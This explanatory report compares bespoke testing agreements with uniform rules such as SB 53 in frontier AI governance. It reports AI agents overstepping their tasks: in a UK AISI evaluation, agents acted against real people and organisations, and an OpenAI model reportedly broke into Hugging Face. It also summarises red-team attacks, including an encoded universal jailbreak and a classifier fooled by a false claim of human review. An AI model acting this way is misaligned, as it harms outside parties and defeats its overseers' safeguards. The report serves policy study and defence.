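# Bespoke deals and uniform rules in the governance of frontier AI developers

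## What is the difference between a bespoke deal and a uniform rule?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. A government that wants a say in how such a company tests and releases its models has two broad ways to get one. It can strike a bespoke deal, an arrangement whose terms it negotiates with that one company. Or it can make a uniform rule, a published requirement that applies in the same terms to every company in a defined class. American governments, federal and state, now use both, sometimes on the same company. (Private evaluators strike bespoke deals with developers too.)

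On May 5, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Government evaluators can examine the companies' models before public release, and developers frequently provide models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a notice from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Testing before release is called pre-deployment evaluation, and an agreement that provides for it is called a testing agreement.

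California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, requires some AI companies to write a safety framework (an account of how they assess and limit severe risks from their models), publish it on their websites, and follow it. The requirement covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that earned, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, under which these duties do not depend on any negotiation or contact between the company and the state.

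### Two distinctions, four combinations

People who argue about deals and rules tend to have in mind a pair like CAISI's agreements and SB 53, which differ in two ways. The agreements are bespoke and voluntary, since no law compelled the three companies to sign, while SB 53 is uniform and binding. All four combinations of these traits exist, including binding bespoke deals and voluntary uniform rules.

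CAISI's testing agreements are bespoke and voluntary. It signed the first ones with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the agency renegotiated them after the change of government to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

A deal can also be legally binding, usually through a consent decree. The two sides of a lawsuit negotiate terms, a judge signs them, and the defendant must then obey them like any other judgment (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining consent decree*). In August 2026, a coalition of 51 attorneys general announced a proposed settlement of this kind with Meta, concerning Instagram and Facebook rather than frontier models. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) described it as still subject to court approval.

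Frontier AI has something close to a decree. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed with OpenAI on October 27, the state agreed not to object to the company's restructuring, and OpenAI accepted conditions on how it would govern itself afterwards. The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes under the memorandum, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. It is a binding agreement rather than a decree because no judge entered it as an order, but like a decree, it sets terms for a single company and is backed by a court.

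The joint pledge is uniform and is a voluntary commitment, meaning that no law compels a company to make it. In July 2023 the White House announced a set of commitments by leading AI companies, and in May 2024 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules by a Washington think tank, counts 20 signatories to the Seoul commitments. Every signatory accepts the same text, but the pledge is not entirely uniform because it covers only the companies that chose to sign. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, describes the result as a floor that binds only the signatories.

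The remaining type is the statute, which is both uniform and binding. Examples include SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

Real arrangements often combine features of both. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary document under a binding law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the European Commission has said that it will focus enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code, and that they can count on "increased trust". SB 53 is also a hybrid, because it requires every large developer to have a framework but lets each company write the contents.

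The US executive order of June 2, 2026 is harder to categorise. It invites developers to give the government access to a covered frontier model up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", the organisations that receive the model ahead of wider release. The government uses a classified threshold to designate which models are covered. Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, treats the order as textbook soft law because a company that declines faces no legal penalty.

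Older work on environmental policy helps a little with sorting such cases. *Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, a collection from the Italian research institute FEEM, distinguishes commitments that polluters make on their own, agreements that industry negotiates with public authorities, and voluntary schemes that an agency designs for firms to join. The OECD uses the same typology. Under it, a safety framework that a developer writes unprompted is a unilateral commitment, and a testing agreement is a negotiated one. The June order looks most like an agency's scheme, though it also involves negotiation because the agencies were to design its details with AI developers.

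"Voluntary" here describes a legal status and reveals little about how free a company feels. Ten days after the June order, the US government issued an export control directive that cut off access to two Anthropic models for people who were not US citizens. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reported that, with that episode still recent, AI companies needed to keep the government happy, regardless of what the order said about choice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the review framework voluntary in name only. The legal category is still worth keeping even if companies are under that pressure, because it determines what a court would do if a company refused.

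### Fair and unfair comparisons

Bespoke deals and uniform rules can each be legally binding or voluntary, so a fair comparison between them holds legal force constant. A court-enforced settlement and a statute are both binding, so a difference in how they perform probably has something to do with negotiation. A testing agreement and a joint pledge allow the same comparison between voluntary commitments. To learn what legal force adds, one would compare a pledge with a statute, since both are uniform. The most natural comparison, between CAISI's agreements and SB 53, varies both factors and cannot separate their effects. A difference attributed to bespoke terms in that comparison may come only from the absence of a penalty.

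Even good evidence against voluntary commitments can be mistaken for evidence against bespoke deals. One reason California's legislature gave for SB 53 was that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. This is an argument against relying on voluntary promises, but not against negotiated terms, because the companies had not negotiated those frameworks with a government. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades several AI governance regimes and finds that the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories have the weakest institutional design, mainly because no institution can make a laboratory modify, delay or withdraw a model. A binding deal could in principle provide that power, and a binding statute would not necessarily do so.

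SB 53 covers reporting and gives no authority over deployment, as the same paper points out. So a difference in what an instrument requires can be mistaken for an effect of its form. The OpenAI memorandum records that a safety committee of the company's nonprofit board can halt the release of a model, and it requires advance notice to the Attorney General of any material change to that authority. Neither document lets the state stop a release, but the memorandum specifies who inside the company can. A statute could also have demanded more than SB 53 does. California's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, so this comparison does not show that deals generally demand more than statutes.

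Some legal scholars doubt that the distinction is worth drawing. *Revisiting the Nature of Regulation*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, argues that all regulation rests on agreements between regulators and the companies they regulate. Its examples include the White House AI commitments and American car safety rules, which look like commands but grew out of talks with manufacturers. If so, the choice between binding and non-binding instruments matters much less than people suppose.

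The history of SB 53 partly supports this. A duty to hire third-party evaluators was added to the bill in July 2025 but dropped from the final text, which CSIS interprets as a sign of how fragile such duties are when industry objects. But a negotiated law is public and applies even to companies that took no part in the negotiations, while a deal sets terms for the company that negotiated it. The essay concedes that regulation isn't always open to negotiation with every company, which is enough to preserve the distinction between a deal and a rule.

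Governments also turn to deals for speed, and did so before AI. Davidoff (2008), in *Puzzled by the government's response to the financial crisis?*, used the phrase "regulation by deal" for the ad hoc rescues that the US government, pushing at the limits of its statutory powers, arranged with banks that year. *Transactional Administration* (2018) describes those deals as a way to avoid constraints that normally slow an agency down, such as the duty to publish a draft rule and take public comments on it. Without that step, outsiders lose the chance to see the proposed terms and object.

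### Three tests

The first question to ask is what an outsider can verify, with what access, and what happens if the company breaks its word. Under SB 53, anyone can read a large developer's framework. The company may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years. Reports of serious safety incidents go to a state emergency office and are exempt from California's public records law. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, large developers that break the rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state Attorney General can sue to recover.

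How much an outsider can see depends on who the outsider is. A testing agreement gives government evaluators far closer access to a model than readers of a published framework have, but everyone else depends on what the agency chooses to release. Compliance can be hard to check even when a deal's text is public. The OpenAI memorandum is published, but the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) found that much of the information needed to judge compliance with it is not. For instance, OpenAI has not said how it interprets "safety and security", the words that determine the scope of the board committee's right of approval.

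Favouritism means different treatment of companies whose risks and conduct are alike. Different terms alone don't prove it, since a developer with a more dangerous model may deserve stricter ones. Checking for favouritism requires some knowledge of the criteria, which secrecy can prevent. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a critical commentary on the June 2026 order, notes that the order never defines "trusted partner" and keeps the designation process classified. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described a similar worry in the industry that, without clear rules, firms end up dealing with personalities and politics as much as policy.

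Uniform rules can also give some companies an advantage. Whoever defines the class of companies a rule covers also decides which ones are exempt, and California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks that its law would not cover. Regulatory capture, the bending of regulation towards the interests of the companies it regulates, can also make a rule serve incumbents even when it treats every company it covers alike.

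The test of entry is what a new developer must know, pay and obtain before it can release a model. SB 53's thresholds are public numbers. A company above the computing threshold but below the revenue one has lighter duties, chiefly a short transparency report for each new model and a report of any critical safety incident within 15 days. When a state department reviews the statute's definitions each year, it must consider whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will cover it. Under the June order, a newcomer can't look up the threshold and has to ask the government whether the order covers it. Any scheme of staged access is harder for developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because these developers can't recall a model after releasing it.

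### Actors and dates

- Frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and Meta appear most often in the American cases.
- CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial models.
- The UK AI Security Institute evaluates frontier models under a framework that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists as voluntary.
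- The European Commission's AI Office can apply the AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models to a model that falls below the Act's computing threshold.
- State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, sue companies, settle with them, and enforce laws such as SB 53.
- Private evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test models by agreement with developers. Some work as embedded assessors, with continuing, employee-like access inside a company, the arrangement that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) examines.

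In November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the safeguards on its model development and testing, and announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit is the latest entry in the timeline below, which runs to early December 2026.

| Date | Event | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Uniform, voluntary | *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* |
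| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Uniform, voluntary | CSIS |
| June 2024 | Enactment of the EU AI Act | Uniform, binding | CSIS |
| August 2024 | First US testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI | Bespoke, voluntary | MeriTalk |
| September 29, 2025 | Enactment of California's SB 53 | Uniform, binding | AGORA |
| October 27, 2025 | OpenAI's memorandum with California | Bespoke, binding | California Attorney General |
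| December 2025 | Signing of New York's RAISE Act | Uniform, binding | CSIS |
| May 5, 2026 | Testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Bespoke, voluntary | NIST |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive order on covered frontier models | Uniform on paper, voluntary | Liu |
| June 12, 2026 | Export control directive on Anthropic's models | Order to one company, binding | CSIS |
| August 2026 | Reported completion of the unpublished federal review framework | Uniform on paper, voluntary | Center for American Progress |
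| November 2026 | California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Lawsuit against one company | California Attorney General |

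## What do testing agreements between AI companies and governments commit anyone to?

The publicly known terms of the American testing agreements commit the parties to fairly little. A company lets government evaluators examine its models before and after release, and the evaluators tell the company what they find. The government has announced no requirement that companies act on the findings and no power for agencies to delay a release. The full texts may go further, but the government has not released them.

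### From two agreements to five

On August 29, 2024, CAISI, then still the US AI Safety Institute, announced the first two agreements, which were memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The parties also planned joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as having no legal force.

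The Trump administration renegotiated the agreements after the institute's mission changed. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shifted the institute's focus more towards national security risks and foreign AI, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended further tasks for the institute but did not make them legal duties. The renegotiated agreements reflect both Lutnick's priorities and the plan's, according to NIST.

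Nobody has said which clauses changed. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said only that the partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The wording of the two announcements gives some idea of the shift. In 2024 the institute wrote of safety research and "potential safety improvements". In 2026 CAISI wrote of national security and "voluntary product improvements", and it wanted the government to clearly understand international AI competition. So the agreements now seem to be partly a way for Washington to learn how American models compare with foreign ones. But these are press notices, and the terms of the agreements may have changed more or less than the wording did.

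The three agreements of May 2026 brought the number of companies with such agreements to five. NIST said the drafters had left enough flexibility to respond quickly to advances in AI. This flexibility is sensible in a field that changes so fast, but it may mean that the parties settle much of the detail one model at a time, where outsiders see even less of it.

### How an evaluation works

The fullest descriptions come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both published accounts of their work with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on September 12, 2025.

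The company first gives government testers more access than any customer would get. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave testers versions of its models with every level of protection, from none to the full set, along with prototypes of new safeguards and internal documents on how the safeguards worked and where they had already failed. During the tests, they could see live scores from Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for harmful content.

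One reason to remove the protections is to measure what a model knows. If it refuses to discuss a nerve agent, the evaluator cannot tell how much it knows about the subject. Testers can also develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong safeguards. NIST says developers "frequently" remove the protections, but that does not establish whether any agreement requires them to.

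Evaluators from elsewhere in government can join CAISI's staff in testing models, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news analysis of the May announcement, lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security among the participants, along with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. CAISI is part of a standards agency and needs their expertise. The Department of Energy, for instance, runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and can judge answers about nuclear weapons that CAISI's computer scientists could not.

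When government testers have access to a model, other agencies do not necessarily have it too. IFP points out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids and other critical systems, still did not have Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release.

Some testing can take place in classified environments, where evaluators can presumably use secret material, for example to check whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct. NIST did not say how often this happens, or what a company learns about results that its staff are not cleared to read.

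Findings then go back to the company, often quickly. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company's teams met UK AISI about once a week from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. Anthropic was in daily contact with government testers during critical phases. The testers attack a safeguard, the company strengthens it, and the testers attack again. The company still decides what to do about a finding, as the phrase "voluntary product improvements" implies.

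None of the announced terms guarantees that the public will learn anything from the testing. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) publicised CAISI's work with the two companies but gave no findings and referred readers to the companies' blogs for the specifics. The main public account of what the government found therefore came from the companies it had tested.

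### What the announcements leave out

The administration had not disclosed the details of its agreements or any controls it might impose after a bad test result, as *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted in May 2026. The table lists the announced terms and the missing ones.

| Matter | What the government has announced | What it has not announced |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Access to "major new models" (2024 wording) | Who decides which models count as major |
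| Timing | Access before and after public release | Any minimum period before launch, or any deadline for results |
| Reduced safeguards | Developers "frequently" supply such versions | Whether they must |
| Response to findings | "Voluntary product improvements" | Whether a company must at least reply |
| Publication | Nothing | Who may publish results, and whether the other side has a veto |
| Exit | Nothing | Notice periods, and what happens to unfinished tests |
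| Delay of a release | Nothing | Whether any clause deals with it |

The gaps on exit and timing probably matter most for safety. A company that can leave without notice can leave just before a test it expects to go badly. A result that arrives after a launch can't inform the decision to launch. Nothing in NIST's announcements suggests a power to delay a release, and such a power would be surprising in a voluntary memorandum.

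Companies and governments don't have to keep these agreements secret. OpenAI's memorandum with California is online, including its termination clause. Outsiders have had little success getting comparable documents from the federal government. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act over the separate review framework that followed the June 2026 executive order, and it reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

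### CAISI's output and capacity

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month since the first agreements, a fast rate for a small agency, so some evaluations were probably quite narrow.

NIST's announcement did not list the evaluations or say how many have public results, but the number looks small. Budd (2026), a US senator who wrote to the White House to defend CAISI's work, cited two published evaluations, from September 2025 and May 2026. Both concern open-weight models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI needs no agreement to test them. The later evaluation compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine public benchmarks and one internal test. The clearest examples for American models are from late 2024, when the US and UK institutes published joint reports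 on tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

CAISI stopped publishing in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the June executive order. Budd asked the White House to let the agency publish "to the extent possible". Five months later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, still described the agency as having stopped publishing. If the Journal's sources were right, an instruction from officials was enough to stop CAISI from publishing, so it hardly matters what the agreements allow it to publish.

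By then, one director of the agency had lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, the next had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The agency also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff were now reporting informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this will lead the agency to soften findings that the industry dislikes, while others think closeness to the president could bring more money.

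IFP put CAISI's budget at about $15 million, which includes $10 million from Congress for the 2026 fiscal year and a share of a $10 million loan that covers two years. (The Associated Press counted only the money from Congress.) IFP estimated that the agency would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan.

That gap covers more than testing. Of the $84 million, IFP assigned $13.7 million to monitoring the field and running evaluations, and $24.6 million to developing tests and standards. The rest would pay for recruiting experts, working with industry and foreign governments, and overheads such as support staff and computing. IFP also estimated that a minimal agency running basic evaluations would cost $26 million, and the administration has requested $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year. IFP made these estimates to argue for a larger budget, but FedScoop's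 *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the agency into law, also thinks it needs a larger budget, close to $100 million a year.

### The British institute's access and findings

UK AISI also relies on voluntary cooperation from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has roughly eight times CAISI's annual allocation. When it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes, models without some of their guardrails and its internal policy guidance. OpenAI also let the testers read the step-by-step reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger, and it switched off the system that bans abusive accounts. With this access, which a real attacker would not have, the testers could find in weeks some flaws that an outsider might never reach.

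UK AISI says its purpose is to help governments understand the risks and to help developers secure their systems. It also publishes results for named American models. It released evaluations of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and later of GPT-5.5, which was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-stage attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

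A much less flattering disclosure came in the summer of 2026, when UK AISI's *Incident Report* described a cyber evaluation of seven models over 122 runs. The institute had given the models open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence of resulting harm. The count is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would see similar behaviour, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and neither company sells its model in the form tested.

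The institute also acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. Some of the task instructions were faulty, which led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. UK AISI discovered the problem on July 28, and Nolan (2026) had reported the findings by August 6 in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The institute plans an independent review by METR.

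All of this came out of voluntary access, which weakens the idea that such arrangements have to be secret. UK AISI embarrassed two of the companies it depends on, and said it was continuing to investigate the incident with both. It did not say whether either company could review or change the report before publication, so it is hard to know how much of this openness is due to the terms and how much to goodwill.

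### Do government findings change what companies do?

There is decent evidence that testing under these agreements leads to fixes. The best-documented case concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for a user. CAISI had early access to it and later found two security flaws while attacking the released version. Its testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then they combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

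This is good but limited evidence. OpenAI named the product, described the attack and gave a time for the repair, and NIST publicly endorsed the claim that CAISI's work had led to concrete improvements. But the fix cost OpenAI little, and any software company would want to close a hole like this, whoever reported it. Anthropic, for example, also relies on public bounty programmes that reward outsiders for finding flaws. The case shows that CAISI's testers are skilled, but not what a company would do with a finding that was expensive to act on.

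Anthropic's account comes closer to that. Government testers devised a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, and encoded the conversation so that Anthropic's usual detection methods missed it. Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness. In another attack, testers got past an early classifier by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched that weakness. A redesign takes more work than a patch, so the restructuring is better evidence of influence than the ChatGPT Agent repair. But it is less well documented, since Anthropic gave no date, did not say which government's testers found the jailbreak, and published no before-and-after measurements.

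OpenAI's work with UK AISI on biological misuse produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of its classifiers. OpenAI says UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a universal attack would have triggered many warnings and probably lost their account. The testers' opinion is stronger evidence than the company's own would be, although here the company is the one reporting it.

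*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that red-teamers found vulnerabilities and OpenAI fixed them, which leaves it unclear how hard the next ones are to find. A long list of repairs could mean that a system is now robust, or that it started with many vulnerabilities.

Government expertise has also shaped a product outside the testing agreements. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier for nuclear misuse that the company developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration and now runs on Claude's traffic. Because the agency helped develop the safeguard, the case is weak evidence of how a company responds to an unwelcome test result.

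The companies chose which of these stories to tell. A company that had ignored a finding would have had little reason to say so, and since June 2026 CAISI has not been publishing reports that might reveal it.

There is much less evidence that a finding changed a release. In their accounts, neither company mentions postponing or cancelling a launch because of a government test. OpenAI said that it did not tie its biological work with UK AISI to any individual launch, and it released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August while that work was under way. OpenAI negotiated with the government before the wide release of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, but by then the administration had used export controls against Anthropic, and the threat of similar treatment could explain the talks even if no test result prompted them. Axios reported that the White House said it had neither approved nor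 disapproved the decision to release the model.

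## Do AI companies keep their voluntary promises?

AI companies sometimes keep their voluntary promises, but outsiders usually can't tell whether they have. In the most thorough study, 16 companies scored an average of 53% for showing publicly that they had done what they promised the White House in 2023. The score measures what companies document, and they may do more or less than that. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, while OpenAI gave up a planned release because the model had done badly in the company's own tests. Older pledges about pollution are easier to judge, because researchers could compare the emissions of companies that signed with those of companies that didn't.

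### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

President Biden brought seven companies to the White House on July 21, 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight promises they made. They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with each other, governments and researchers. They also promised to protect their models' weights (the trained parameters) from theft and to help outsiders report flaws. The other four promises were to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, to publish what their systems could and couldn't do, to study harms to society, and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

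Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The promises were meant to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House never created a way to monitor the promises or report progress to the public.

The July promises also applied only to models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and any other model then on the market. A July signer that never surpassed GPT-4 could therefore argue that the promises required very little of it. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own best model.

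Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, including Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. Later additions brought the total to 20. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

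Unlike most of the White House promises, the promise to publish had a deadline (the February 2025 AI summit in Paris), and anyone could check whether a company had met it. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted only 12 companies with published policies. Roughly two in five signers had apparently failed to keep this fairly easy promise, and they faced no penalty.

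### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues set out to measure how far the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had kept them. The commitments didn't define success, so the researchers split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. For example, they turned the promise about research on societal risks into four questions, including whether the company took steps to protect children.

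They then looked for evidence in what each company had deliberately made public by the end of 2024, leaving out press reports, leaks and outside analysis. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50% each, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43% and Scale AI 40%. Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI each scored 37%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

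Scores varied even more between commitments than the company averages might suggest.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Many companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models |
| Public reporting | 64% | Every company reported its model's capabilities |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
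| Information sharing | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with government |
| Testing by simulated attack (red-teaming) | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 23% | Ten companies scored zero |

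(The last average comes from the study's score tables. Its abstract gives 17%.)

Companies did best on promises that took little effort to keep or helped them sell something. Describing a model's capabilities is ordinary marketing, and every company did it. The high score for marking content is partly due to the scoring method, though the eight companies that made audio or image models still averaged 84%.

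OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government through their 2024 memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute. These bespoke deals were the only evidence that any company had kept this part of a uniform pledge.

Early signers scored higher, with an average of 69% for the July 2023 group and 45% for the September group. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. They suggest that the first group's business was closer to what the commitments asked for. That seems right, partly because Inflection also signed in July but scored only 37%, below the September average. The other six July signers took the top six places. They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, and they include some of the largest companies in the world,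 with plenty of staff to write safety documents. Companies that signed early were probably already inclined to do these things, and there is little reason to think that signing changed them.

### Why a low score does not prove a breach

A zero in this study means the researchers did not find enough public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may have broken the promise, or it may have kept it without telling anyone. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

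Weight security shows the difficulty best. A company that protects its models carefully has good reason not to describe how it does so, and Wang and colleagues accept that full openness could weaken security. But at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on the subject, so some disclosure must be possible. The scores of zero for ten companies are a reason to ask those companies questions, but they are weak evidence that any of them left weights unprotected. Some of the companies also mostly didn't develop their own models.

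The scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even where a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its work with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. All the evidence came from the companies, so a confident public statement could earn a point that an inspection might have taken away. The researchers did reject some claims, such as Salesforce's bounty programme for reporting security flaws, because the company had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

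The study can't measure whether the pledge changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that didn't sign. It recommends that future signers report after six months, partly to show what they did that they would not have done without signing.

They also recommend making the promises more precise and fitting them to the company. They are sceptical of giving the same text to a developer of frontier models and a company that mostly uses other people's models, and would tailor the terms either to each company or to its role in the supply chain. Tailoring to each company is close to a bespoke deal, while tailoring by role could still be a uniform rule that better defines which companies it covers.

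### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, the Trump administration obtained a new set of promises from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, did not sign this time. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the agreement the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The document Trump published is titled White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

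The two-page text has four points, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
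3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that repairs happen.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The government announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves because the models' complexity made them very hard for outsiders to get into. The record of the testing agreements suggests otherwise. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers.

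The companies may not have given up much. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that they had already adopted several of the practices. For example, they had guardrails against cyberattacks, but these had not stopped an OpenAI model from breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, earlier that year. For a company that already follows most of the practices, the auditor is the useful part of the accord.

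Implementation has been quicker than in 2023. A White House task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. It began with a 120-day clock and told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On December 3 it met the signers (with SpaceX now representing xAI), and they agreed on the dates that Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

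| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

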